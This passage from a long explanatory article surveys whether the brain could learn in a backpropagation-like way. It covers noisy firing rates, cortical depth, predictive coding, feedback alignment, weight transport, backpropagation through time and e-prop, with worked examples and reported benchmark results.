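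Firing rates are much less suited to carrying error signals because they can't be negative, have a ceiling, and are noisy. Lillicrap and colleagues count these limits among the main obstacles to backpropagation in the brain, since backpropagated errors can be positive or negative and can take extreme values.

One neuron can signal only roughly four levels in 100 milliseconds. If it fires at up to 100 spikes per second, a high rate for the cortex, it produces between 0 and about 10 spikes in that time. If spikes arrive at random, the count varies from trial to trial by about the square root of its average. Levels two standard deviations apart then have averages of roughly 0, 1, 4 and 9 spikes, and a receiving cell would still often mistake one level for the next.

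The problem is worse if the neuron must also signal the error's sign. It could fire 5 spikes when there is no error, more for a positive error and fewer for a negative one. The noise at that baseline is about 2.2 spikes, so the count can distinguish negative, zero and positive errors but shows hardly anything about their size. Separate cells for positive and negative errors would help, but would require twice as many cells.

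Pooling many neurons reduces the noise, but the number needed grows with the square of the range:

| Largest error ÷ smallest detectable error | Neurons needed per error signal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 billion |

The last figure is more than twice the number of neurons in a human brain. Ten sigmoid layers produce a factor of a million.

The brain could also average over time. If each experience changes a synapse only slightly, noise averages out over many repetitions, and observing one neuron 200,000 times works as well as observing 200,000 neurons once. Learning doesn't need fine gradations either. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes deep networks that work with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. The objection is therefore weak if errors stay within a factor of ten or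 so, but strong if they shrink a millionfold. Which case applies to the cortex depends partly on how many stages an error would have to cross.

### How deep is the cortex?

In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen arranged 32 visual areas of the macaque monkey into a hierarchy with ten cortical levels. The timing of brain responses also suggests a modest number of stages. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues briefly flashed photographs and asked people whether each one contained an animal. Electrical recordings from the scalp began to differ between the two kinds of photograph after about 150 milliseconds. At roughly 10 milliseconds per stage, that leaves time for perhaps 15 stages, including those in the eye. At the same rate, a network of 100 layers would need a second. Antikythera's *Ourselves* likewise says that artificial networks can have up to hundreds of layers, but that a brain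 would be useless if visual signals had to cross so many.

A signal usually crosses several synapses within each area, so twenty or thirty in a row may be a better guess than ten. If each step multiplied the error by 0.9, 35% would remain after ten steps and 4% after thirty. If each step multiplied it by 0.5, about a thousandth would remain after ten steps and a billionth after thirty. So modest depth helps only if something keeps the factor at each step near 1.

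Connections that skip areas shorten the route further. In *How deep is the brain?*, Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) propose the shallow brain hypothesis, which stresses that every cortical area, high or low in the hierarchy, exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023), the hypothesis holds that the brain combines slow computations that climb the hierarchy with fast parallel ones that pass through few stages and can provide shortcuts to decisions.

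Mendes reports in *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision* that in a 2026 simulation by Kwangjun Lee and colleagues, the route beneath the cortex could handle simple responses to a stimulus, while harder tasks relied on the deep cortical network. If real brains divide the work this way, even an early visual area has some influence on behaviour through only a few synapses, and an error might return by an equally short path. But the shortcut would help least with the harder tasks, which are the ones that make deep credit assignment useful.

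Loops can make a computation deeper than the number of areas suggests, because activity that circulates through the same few areas passes through many stages of computation. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) built networks with at most four hidden layers in a ring, where the depth of the computation depends on how long activity circulates. An error never has to travel more than once around the ring. One version solved 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and harder puzzles took more time, as they do for people.

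### Networks that settle have the same trouble

The ring belongs to a family of alternatives to backpropagation that replace the backward pass with settling, in which the activity of a network with feedback changes until it stabilizes. Researchers have studied the effects of depth most closely in predictive coding networks. In these networks, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and activity shifts to reduce the prediction errors before any weights change. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops sharply beyond five to seven layers.

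Mohammadi and Ororbia separate two causes. Once the network has settled, the error at each layer is the error above it times the weights and slopes in between, which is the same product as in backpropagation. Before it has settled, there is an extra loss. A simulation moves the activities in small steps of size λ, and at the start only the output has an error:

```
after 1 step:     the layer below the output moves in proportion to λ
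after 2 steps:    the next layer down moves in proportion to λ²
after k steps:    the first signal to arrive k layers down is proportional to λᵏ
```

When λ = 0.1, the first signal to reach a unit ten layers below the output is one ten-billionth of the output error, even if every weight and slope is 1. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) derived this decay in *ePC* and found that some deep networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly. If a simulation stops earlier, its first layers remain untrained, even though the activities may look settled. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) proved a matching exponential bound in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment*.

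Goemaere and colleagues attribute the decay to digital simulation and expect a physical circuit, such as the brain, to settle efficiently at any depth. They are right that the powers of λ come from simulating time in discrete steps, but a continuous system still takes time to settle. In a linear chain with weights of 1 and both ends held fixed, the equations of predictive coding become those of heat spreading along a rod, and the slowest component decays over about L²/π² time constants, where L is the number of layers. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, that is 0.1 seconds for 10 layers and 10 seconds for 100. An electronic chip could be fast enough for this not to matter. Neurons are probably fast enough for 10 layers but not for 100.

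### Repairs and the depths they reach

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers using the residual connections and 1/√L scaling that stabilise backpropagation. Their networks reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The scaling keeps activities in range but doesn't speed up settling. Mohammadi and Ororbia found that errors still took thousands of steps to reach the early layers of such a network, and argue that the residual connections carry the input past middle layers that have hardly learned. The middle layers must contribute something, though, since Innocenti and colleagues found that cutting settling to a single step hurt performance, especially in deeper networks.

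Mohammadi and Ororbia removed the forward shortcuts to rule out such a bypass. They replaced them with feedback shortcuts, which are fixed random connections that carry the output error directly to the hidden layers at every step of settling.

| Layers | Ordinary predictive coding | With direct error connections | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
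| 16 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 32 | 13.4% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| 128 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

These scores are for handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%. On the clothing pictures, the 128-layer network scored 82.1%, against 85.6% for backpropagation. A 32-layer network still scored 93.9% when feedback went only to every fifth layer. Such sparse feedback makes the scheme easier to imagine in cortex, where some feedback also skips areas.

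In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) kept the wiring between neighbouring layers and gave each layer a running total of its own past prediction errors, which influences the layer's activity. In the two-synapse network, the hidden unit's total would settle at 2, the negative of backpropagation's error signal of −2. Errors travel through the network faster with this change, and the method matched backpropagation on the clothing pictures at depths up to 128, with only two steps of settling per layer. Every neuron needs a second variable to store this total, and whether real neurons have one is an open question.

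No local rule can eliminate the time errors take to travel. In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) prove that if units communicate only over short distances, the time an error needs to reach all of them grows at least with the width of the tissue. The length of the computation matters less than this width. They folded a chain of 65,536 units onto a flat grid and added links between neighbours, which left every unit within 258 steps of the output. The networks they trained had chains of at most 256 units.

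Goemaere and colleagues' version computes the same settled state but gives up locality, using the machinery of backpropagation to send errors to all layers at once. An 18-layer residual network trained this way scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against 92.4% for ordinary backpropagation. The method is a good research tool, but its lack of locality makes it a poor candidate for a brain mechanism.

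A network of ordinary depth trained on a hard task may be better evidence about the cortex than a 128-layer network trained on an easy one. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation. They used a step size of 1, at which the factor λᵏ no longer shrinks the error signal.

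The cortex has far more neurons at each level than it has levels. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, prove that in linear residual networks with suitable scaling, the weight changes of predictive coding approach those of backpropagation as width grows relative to depth. They also find close agreement in wide nonlinear networks, and suggest that the brain's proportions would favour this agreement. But the proof assumes that activity has fully settled, and the 2025 work on μPC found that settling gets harder with both width and depth. Most of these simulations also still pass errors between layers through exact copies of the forward weights.

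## Sending errors back without copying the forward weights

In backpropagation, the connections that carry errors back must have the same strengths as the forward synapses and must keep matching them as they change with learning. This is called the weight transport problem, and neither of the obvious solutions works.

One way to send errors back without copying the forward weights is to use the same axon that carried the activity forward. Cells do carry molecules from the tips of their axons to the cell body, and some early theories built on this. But as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) point out in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, this transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. It covers a few hundred millimetres a day at best, so a molecule would take hours to travel between cortical areas, while a spike takes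 milliseconds.

The other is to pair every forward connection with one running the opposite way, but real cortical wiring only partly fits this pattern. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (Ji-An and Benna, 2024) uses measurements from local cortical circuits, where about 31% of connected pairs of neurons had synapses in both directions. The strengths of those paired synapses had a correlation of 0.36, whereas backpropagation requires a correlation of 1.

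Pairing every forward synapse with a feedback synapse wouldn't be enough, because a feedback axon carries activity, not the strength of the forward synapse. David Zipser and David Rumelhart suggested giving each forward synapse and its feedback partner the same change at every step. If the two start equal, they stay equal, and the network computes exactly what backpropagation does. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* objects that this brings back the implausible symmetry. The proposal also doesn't explain how two synapses on different cells could make identical changes.

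### Fixed random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues tried something that looks as if it should fail. They replaced Wᵀ with a matrix B of random numbers and never changed it:

```
backpropagation:       δ_l = (Wᵀ_{l+1} δ_{l+1}) ∘ f′(a_l)
feedback alignment:    δ_l = (B_{l+1} δ_{l+1}) ∘ f′(a_l)      B random and fixed
```

The forward weights still change by the usual product of error signal and activity. For this to reduce the error, a layer's vector of error signals, with one coordinate per neuron, only has to point within 90° of the one backpropagation would send, so B doesn't have to equal Wᵀ. With a random B, the angle starts at about 90°, which makes the error signals useless at first. Since B never changes, the forward weights have to align with it.

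Small networks, at least, can learn when errors are sent back through fixed random weights, a method called feedback alignment. Lillicrap and colleagues tested it in a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. It reduced the error as fast as backpropagation did, while a rule that sent the same reward to every neuron was slow. The angle between the error signals that feedback alignment and backpropagation would send to the hidden units shrank during training but never reached zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment got 2.1% of the test images wrong and backpropagation 2.4%. When the researchers deleted half of the forward and half of the backward weights at random, so that two cells had only a 25% chance of connecting both ways, feedback alignment got 2.4% wrong.

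### A backward weight with the wrong sign

Suppose the backward weight in the two-synapse network is −0.3 and w2 is 2. The output's error signal is −1, so backpropagation would send the hidden unit −2, a signal to increase its activity. Feedback alignment would send 0.3, a signal to decrease it.

The second synapse still learns correctly, because it is right next to the output error, but it can't make up for the first. With a small learning rate η, the first step lowers w1 by 0.3η and raises w2 by 0.5η, and the error grows by about 0.35η. If the steps stay small, learning goes like this:

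| w1 | w2 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2.42 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.7 | 1.6 | −1.12 | 4.87 |
| −1.2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.04 |
| −1.5 | −1.33 | 2 | 0 |

The error grows almost tenfold before it falls. Learning ends at w1 = −1.5 and w2 = −4/3, which give the right output of 2. The backward weight never changed, but w2 now has the same sign as the backward weight, so the feedback is no longer wrong.

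The two learning rules explain why:

```
each step:      Δw1 = ηB(2 − y)          Δw2 = η(2 − y)w1
therefore:      Δw2 = (w1/B) Δw1
so in small steps:   w2 − w1²/(2B) stays constant      (here about 2.42)
```

The term w1²/(2B) always has the sign of B. As w1 moves away from zero in either direction, the term grows in magnitude, and w2 has to move with it. In the example, B pushes w1 below zero, which makes the hidden activity negative. From then on, the second synapse's learning rule lowers w2. Lillicrap and colleagues describe the same process in larger networks, where information about B builds up in the first layer's weights and then passes through the hidden activity into the next layer's weights.

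This rescue doesn't always happen. If the network starts at w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 1.2, it reaches the target at about w1 = 1.47 and w2 = 1.36, with w2 still opposite in sign to the feedback. The second synapse corrects the output before the first does much harm. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) reports a related result for two-layer networks, whose forward weights align with the random feedback only if training includes regularisation, which keeps weights small. The small network suggests a reason, since the constant in the last line depends on the starting weights and never changes. If both weights also decay slightly at every step, the influence of the starting weights fades, and learning can stop only where w2 = w1²/B, which always has the same sign as B.

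The rescue also needs a hidden activity that can become negative, and firing rates can't. If the hidden unit were rectified, w1 would fall to zero, the unit would go silent and learning would stop with an output of 0. *Learning efficient backprojections across cortical hierarchies in real time* (Max, Kriener and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse failure in a chain of two model neurons. The chain started with negative weights and fixed negative feedback, and had to imitate another chain with positive weights. Its weights diverged. Large networks have some protection, since about half of their random backward weights start with the right sign.

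### Why random feedback fails on harder images

Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, simplified the wiring further. In direct feedback alignment, the output error goes straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix:

```
direct feedback alignment:    δ_l = (B_l δ_L) ∘ f′(a_l)
```

The error does not have to pass through the layers in between. With only one hidden unit, as in the two-synapse network, the direct and layer-by-layer versions are identical. A network that Nøkland trained with the direct version misread 1.45% of handwritten digits.

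Handwritten digits are an easy test, though. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) reported the first serious trial on ImageNet. Ordinary convolutional networks use the same weights at every position in the image, but the brain has no known way of copying weights like that, so the networks in this trial did not share weights. Networks trained with backpropagation labelled 28.6% of the test images correctly, and those trained with feedback alignment labelled 6.9% correctly. Guessing would score 0.1%.

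The same study tested difference target propagation, in which feedback carries desired activities instead of errors. It scored 1.7% at best, even though it used a gradient to set the targets for the last hidden layer. A version without that gradient scored 0.7%. Bartunov and colleagues suspected that a class label contains too little information to set useful targets for a large layer. They couldn't run direct feedback alignment because its feedback matrices didn't fit in a 16-gigabyte graphics card's memory.

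They had designed the networks around target propagation, so a poor choice of architecture doesn't explain its low score. But they thought it was too early to reject the method, because engineers had spent years tuning network designs for backpropagation and hardly any time tuning them for the alternatives.

Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, offer an explanation for the failure of random feedback. They compared 100 successive updates to one layer of a small image network. Backpropagation's updates spanned nearly 100 independent directions, while feedback alignment's ended up spanning about 12. They suggest that the forward weights begin to align with the random feedback weights B, but alignment stalls because the updates keep changing the forward weights along the same few directions.

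If this is right, spreading the updates over more directions should help. Boeshertz and colleagues did this with Muon, a training method that gives every direction in an update equal strength. Accuracy in a network with four convolutional layers rose from 58.3% to 69.8%. Adding random noise to the updates had no such effect, so the extra directions have to come from the learning signal. On ImageNet, Muon and normalised activities together raised feedback alignment's accuracy from 0.1% to 20.2% in AlexNet, an older network. Backpropagation with the same aids reached 56.6%. Muon needs information about a whole table of weights at once, so it can help diagnose the problem but doesn't model a synapse.

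### Feedback that learns

If the forward weights can't adapt well enough to fixed feedback, the feedback could adapt to them. The least demanding change is to copy only the sign of each forward weight, as *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) does. In the two-synapse network, the backward weight would be 1 instead of 2, so the hidden unit would get a signal with the right sign but half the right size. *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (2018) also found that matching signs can be enough for results competitive with backpropagation. But the sign is still information about a distant synapse, and something has to transport it. Brain development might set up matching signs in advance, if forward weights never change sign afterward.

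The Kolen–Pollack method learns both sign and size. Kolen and Pollack noticed in 1994 that two synapses come to match if they undergo identical changes and both decay, even if they start out different. Their proposal still had to transport the changes. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, found a circuit in which each synapse can work out the change for itself:

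```
forward synapse:     ΔW = −η δ_{l+1} hᵀ_l − λW
feedback synapse:    ΔB = −η h_l δᵀ_{l+1} − λB
```

Both rules multiply the activity h by the error signal δ. The forward synapse receives h as its input and δ as its teaching signal, while the feedback synapse receives them in the opposite roles. The product therefore changes both weights equally, and the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − λ at each step. In the two-synapse network, a backward weight of −0.3 starts 2.3 away from w2. With λ = 0.01, that gap halves every 69 steps. A larger λ shrinks it faster but can interfere with learning the task.

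Akrout and colleagues also proposed the weight mirror, in which feedback synapses learn from noise instead of error. The network periodically stops its normal work, and the cells of one layer fire at random. Their noise passes up through the forward weights, and the forward cells at both ends copy their activity onto the feedback cells. Each feedback synapse then changes in proportion to the product of the activities on its two sides. In the two-synapse network, where w2 is 2, if the hidden unit produces noise n, the output is 2n and the product is 2n². The average product is 2 times the variance of the noise, so the backward weight becomes proportional to w2, with the same sign. Akrout and colleagues suggest that this could happen during sleep or in a pause after practice.

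Phaseless Alignment Learning, the method of Max and colleagues, doesn't need the pause. Every neuron is always slightly noisy, and its noise travels up to the next layer and returns in the feedback, mixed with slower signals about the task. The feedback synapse filters out the slow part and multiplies the rest by its own neuron's noise. On average, this product again follows the forward weight, while the slow part remains available to train the forward synapses. In the two-neuron chain, the backward weight switched from negative to positive and the chain then learned its task. On a small classification problem designed to expose poor error signals, the method had an error rate of 4.0%, against 7.8% with fixed random feedback. On handwritten digits, the rates were 3.9% and 4.7%. The method hasn't yet been tested at the scale of ImageNet, partly because Max and colleagues simulate the neurons'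 continuous dynamics, which is slow.

These methods all end with feedback weights that closely or roughly mirror the forward ones. Ji-An and Benna's product feedback alignment avoids even that by sending the error through an extra population of neurons:

```
extra population:    e = B δ_{l+1}              B random and fixed
layer below:         δ_l = (R e) ∘ f′(a_l)      R learns
change in R:         proportional to h_l eᵀ
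```

The learning synapse uses its input from an extra neuron and the forward activity h of the cell it connects to. The forward weights come to match the product of R and B, but not either matrix alone. This requires BᵀB to be close to the identity matrix, so that passing an error through B and then Bᵀ leaves it nearly unchanged. Random weights satisfy this when the extra population is large, and Ji-An and Benna made it ten times the size of the layer that sends the error. No pair of neurons needs connections in both directions.

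### ImageNet results since 2019

Networks with learned feedback perform almost as well as networks trained with backpropagation. The first six rows below come from Akrout and colleagues and the last two from Ji-An and Benna. The last column gives backpropagation's score in the same test.

| Network | Feedback weights | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | fixed, random | 2.6% | 69.9% |
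| ResNet-18 | signs copied | 60.8% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-18 | weight mirror | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Kolen–Pollack | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-50 | weight mirror | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Kolen–Pollack | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-18 | product, random B | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-18 | product, orthogonal B | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Copied signs did better when Akrout and colleagues normalised the activities at a different point, reaching 62.2% with ResNet-18 and 67.4% with ResNet-50. An orthogonal B makes BᵀB exactly the identity, but Ji-An and Benna don't know of a biological rule that could produce one, so the random version is the fairer test.

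Kolen–Pollack seems less dependable than the table suggests. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) confirmed that it matches backpropagation on these two networks, but found that it does worse on a variant of ResNet-50 and on deeper networks of 101 and 152 layers. Its best settings also depended heavily on the architecture. But the method still worked when the forward and backward changes differed by some noise, which any biological version would have to tolerate.

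All of these networks avoid copying weights from the forward path to the feedback path, but they are convolutional, so they still copy weights across the image. Bartunov and colleagues had removed both kinds of copying, which makes their test harder. Even backpropagation was less accurate without copying weights across the image, scoring 28.6% instead of 36.1%.

Transformers are harder to train with random feedback. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tried direct feedback alignment on a small vision transformer and reached 0.72% accuracy on ImageNet. They attribute this to the fixed feedback matrix, which mixes the output errors the same way every time, even though a hidden unit's effect on the output depends on what the other units are doing. So they trained a small network at each feedback point to predict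 the correct label from the hidden activity there, and used that network's slopes to translate the output error. This raised accuracy to 66.27%, compared with 73.58% for backpropagation.

That is a big improvement but weak evidence about weight transport. Lin and colleagues divided the transformer into only three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each. When they divided a 32-layer residual network into 16 blocks instead of 4, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.4% to 81.5%, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. The extra networks also have their own hidden layer, and computing their slopes requires using their weights in both directions. The method therefore reduces the weight transport problem to the size of those networks but doesn't remove it.

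### The cells that would carry the errors

Backward weights do not have to match the forward ones exactly, and several local rules can bring them close enough to train a large image network. The weight transport problem, as Grossberg and Crick posed it, is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out backprop-like learning in the cortex.

It is harder to say whether the cortex uses any of these rules. Kolen–Pollack and the weight mirror drive the correlation between forward and feedback weights toward 1, while the measured correlation between paired synapses is 0.36. But that measurement comes from neighbouring cells, and the theory concerns feedback between layers, which in the brain probably means between areas. In the circuits of Akrout and colleagues, the matching synapses also connect two different pairs of cells, so recording both directions of a single pair would miss them. Ji-An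 and Benna estimate that the correlation over all connected pairs is about 0.2 and show that a mixture of learning rules could produce it. A suitable mixture could produce almost any value between 0 and 1, so the fit is poor evidence for their method.

The circuits also assume extensive wiring. In the Kolen–Pollack circuit, each forward cell has a partner in the feedback path that sends its error signal to that particular cell and receives the cell's activity in return. This return connection would also let the partner compute the slope f′, which could answer the earlier question of how a feedback pathway might scale errors by each neuron's responsiveness. But anatomists have not identified such a partner population in the neocortex. The closest equivalent is in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, where each of the main output cells receives a single climbing fibre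 that can carry a teaching signal. Lillicrap and colleagues modelled their feedback neurons partly on these fibres, which fire steadily at rest and so can signal a negative error by slowing down.

In most of these models, the error signal changes synapses without changing the activity of the forward cells. Real cortical feedback does affect the activity of the cells it reaches, as Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge. A model can avoid partner cells by having the same neuron carry both the forward signal and the error, with the error confined to its apical dendrite. But the error would still need to be either positive or negative, and the long-range axons that carry cortical feedback are mostly excitatory, so a negative error would have to pass through local inhibitory cells.

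## Learning from events that are separated in time

A spoken sentence lasts several seconds, and a reward can come long after the choice that earned it. By the time the brain detects an error, the activity of the neurons responsible has usually changed. Backpropagation can assign credit exactly across such delays, but only by storing the network's past activity and working through it in reverse.

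### Backpropagation through time

The loops in the cortex make it a recurrent network, whose activity depends partly on its own recent past. To train such a network, engineers unroll it, treating each time step as a separate layer with its own copy of every neuron and the same weights in every copy. One second of activity in steps of 1 millisecond becomes a network of 1,000 layers. Backpropagation through time is ordinary backpropagation on this unrolled network:

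```
forward:         a_t = W h_{t−1} + U x_t        h_t = f(a_t)
backward:        δ_t = (g_t + Wᵀ δ_{t+1}) ∘ f′(a_t)
weight change:   ΔW = −η Σ_t δ_t hᵀ_{t−1}
```

U holds the weights on the input x, and W holds the weights of the loops. The term g_t measures how activity at step t affects the error at that step, and Wᵀ δ_{t+1} adds the effect of that activity on all later errors. Each weight appears in every copy of the network, so its total change is the sum of its changes from all time steps.

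Suppose the hidden unit of the two-synapse network keeps half of its activity from one step to the next. The input is 1 at step 0 and 0 afterward, and the error is measured only at step 2. The hidden activity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125, so the final output is 0.25, which is 1.75 below the target. Multiplying the output's error of −1.75 by w2 gives the hidden unit an error signal of −3.5 at step 2. This signal halves with each step back in time, to −1.75 at step 1 and −0.875 at step 0. The input is nonzero only at step 0, so the gradient for w1 is −0.875 times 1, or −0.875.

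So the first synapse can't learn anything until the sequence is over. In *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*, Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out that a physical network would also need a lot of extra circuitry to store its activity, recall it and replay it in reverse. An animal's experience has no natural end at which to stop and do this. Engineers often cut long sequences into short windows and run the backward pass on each, but a window must be long enough to contain both cause and effect. When Ellenberger and colleagues trained a chain of just two slow neurons this way, learning stalled or diverged if the windows were too short. Long windows bring back the problem of errors that vanish or explode.

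The brain does replay some things backward. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats paused after running along a track, cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, repeated their firing from the run in reverse order. But this replay is a brief, compressed sequence of places, while backpropagation through time needs the detailed activity of every neuron, with matching error signals alongside it.

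### Running the calculation forward

Real-time recurrent learning, which Ronald Williams and David Zipser published in 1989, gets the gradient without going back. For every synapse s and every neuron, it keeps a running total M of how much a small change in that synapse's weight would have altered the neuron's present activity. When an error appears, the network can use it at once:

```
influence:    M_t = f′(a_t) ∘ (W M_{t−1} + direct effect of synapse s at step t)
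gradient:     Σ_t g_t · M_t
```

The method's memory and computation grow quickly with the size of the network. A fully connected network of N neurons has N² synapses, so M has N³ entries, and updating each entry takes about N multiplications. A network of 100 neurons needs a million entries and 100 million multiplications per step, while one of 1,000 neurons needs a billion entries and a trillion multiplications. The method is also not local, because each synapse would have to store a separate number for every neuron in the network, and updating those numbers requires the weights of synapses on other cells.

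Most of this bookkeeping disappears if each synapse tracks only its effect on the receiving neuron. Each synapse then stores one number, which can serve as an eligibility trace, as in the SuperSpike rule for spiking networks. Neuroscientists call such rules three-factor rules. The first two factors are the activity of the two cells the synapse connects, and the third is a later signal, such as a pulse of dopamine or feedback from other neurons, that must arrive before the trace fades.

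In the three-step example, the first synapse's trace starts at 1, the size of the input, and halves at each step, just as the hidden activity does:

| Step | Input | Hidden activity | Error signal (computed backward) | Trace (computed forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.875 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | −3.5 | 0.25 |

Backpropagation through time multiplies the error signal by the input at step 0. The three-factor rule multiplies the error signal at step 2 by what is left of the trace, which gives −3.5 × 0.25, or −0.875 again. The answers agree because the trace decays at exactly the same rate as the neuron's state, and there is only one hidden neuron for the input to affect.

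Cortical synapses have traces of this kind. In 2015 Kaiwen He, Alfredo Kirkwood and colleagues stimulated pairs of connected cells in slices of rodent cortex. They found that the pairing alone left no lasting change, but the synapses strengthened or weakened if noradrenaline or serotonin arrived within a few seconds. Those chemicals spread widely, so they resemble a scalar teaching signal more than a separate signal for each neuron.

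### E-prop

A trace of this kind can hold a surprisingly large part of the gradient, even in a network of spiking neurons with loops. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proved that the gradient for a synapse from neuron i to neuron j splits into two factors at each time step:

```
gradient:            dE/dW_ji = Σ_t L_j(t) × e_ji(t)
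trace:               e_ji(t) = effect of W_ji on neuron j's spiking at t,
                               through j's own internal state
ideal signal:        L_j(t) = total effect of j's spiking at t on the error
signal in e-prop:    L_j(t) = Σ_k B_jk (y_k(t) − target_k(t))
```

The eligibility trace is exact, and the synapse can compute it as events happen. The ideal learning signal is not available in time, because it includes later errors that a spike causes by setting off spikes in other neurons. E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, ignores these indirect effects and sends only the current error at each output k to neuron j, through a feedback weight B_jk. These weights can copy the forward weights, be random and fixed, or be learned.

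For a simple spiking neuron, the trace is much the same as SuperSpike's. With the usual membrane time constant of about 20 milliseconds, it fades too quickly to bridge most delays in behaviour. Bellec and colleagues therefore gave some neurons a threshold that rises after each spike and takes between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds to recover. Each spike then affects how readily the neuron fires much later, so the trace also lasts longer. According to Allen Institute data that Bellec and colleagues cite, about 20% of neurons in mouse visual cortex and about 40% in the human frontal lobe adapt in a similar way.

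One test of e-prop copied an experiment with rodents. The animal runs down a virtual corridor, sees cues on the left and right, and at the end must turn toward the side that had more of them. Each trial lasted 2,250 milliseconds, and error signals reached the network only in the last 150 milliseconds, more than a second after the final cue. E-prop learned the task, though it needed more training than backpropagation through time. Without the network's adapting neurons, even backpropagation through time failed.

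On a standard speech test with recordings of 630 people, e-prop performed nearly as well as backpropagation through time, at both identifying the sound in each 10-millisecond slice and transcribing whole sentences. A version of e-prop that learns from reward multiplies each neuron's learning signal and trace by one global number, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. This version learned to play the Atari games Pong and Fishing Derby from the screen image, and in Fishing Derby it matched conventional methods that rely on backpropagation through time.

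E-prop can fail because of the term it drops. Bellec and colleagues inserted extra layers of neurons between the recurrent network and its output, so that the recurrent neurons could affect the output only through other cells. Backpropagation through time still learned the corridor task, but e-prop with copied feedback weights did not, because the recurrent neurons had no direct effect on the error and so their learning signal was zero. Most cortical neurons are also connected only indirectly to the output, many synapses away from any muscle. Random feedback weights would still send such neurons a signal, but Bellec and colleagues expect this method to fail on hard image tasks in deep networks, as feedback alignment does.

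The theory makes a testable prediction that a synapse's trace should last about as long as the receiving neuron's past firing affects its present firing. Ellenberger and colleagues consider a similar requirement a weakness of random feedback online learning, a close relative of e-prop. They think it would be an odd coincidence if the timescale of a synapse's chemistry matched that of the electrical leak of a cell's membrane. Evolution could have tuned one to the other, but measuring both timescales would settle the matter better than arguing about plausibility.

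### Estimating an error before it arrives

*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) describes e-prop as one of several methods that achieve locality by omitting much of the gradient. The theory of Ellenberger and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) keeps the indirect effects and estimates them.

The estimate relies on neurons that respond to how fast their voltage is changing as well as to the voltage itself:

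```
output:    r = f(u + τ_r du/dt)
```

If the voltage u is rising by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond and τ_r is 10 milliseconds, the neuron fires as if its voltage were already 1 millivolt higher, which is roughly the value it will reach 10 milliseconds later. Ellenberger and colleagues call this prospective coding. Real neurons do this to some extent. For example, their sodium channels partly shut down during a slow rise in voltage, so a fast rise triggers spikes more easily.

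A neuron's membrane also smooths its input, which delays the signal by about τ_m, the membrane time constant. If τ_m is 100 milliseconds and τ_r is 20, the output reflects slowly changing input from about 80 milliseconds ago. Backpropagation through time would correct for this by fetching the error from 80 milliseconds in the future. In the theory, each forward neuron has a partner that carries its error, and the partner has the two time constants swapped:

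```
δ_l = look ahead by τ_m [ smooth over τ_r [ (Wᵀ_{l+1} δ_{l+1}) ∘ f′ ] ]
```

The partner therefore runs about 80 milliseconds ahead of the error it receives. The innermost bracket is ordinary backpropagation. When the two constants are equal, the other operations cancel, leaving only ordinary backpropagation.

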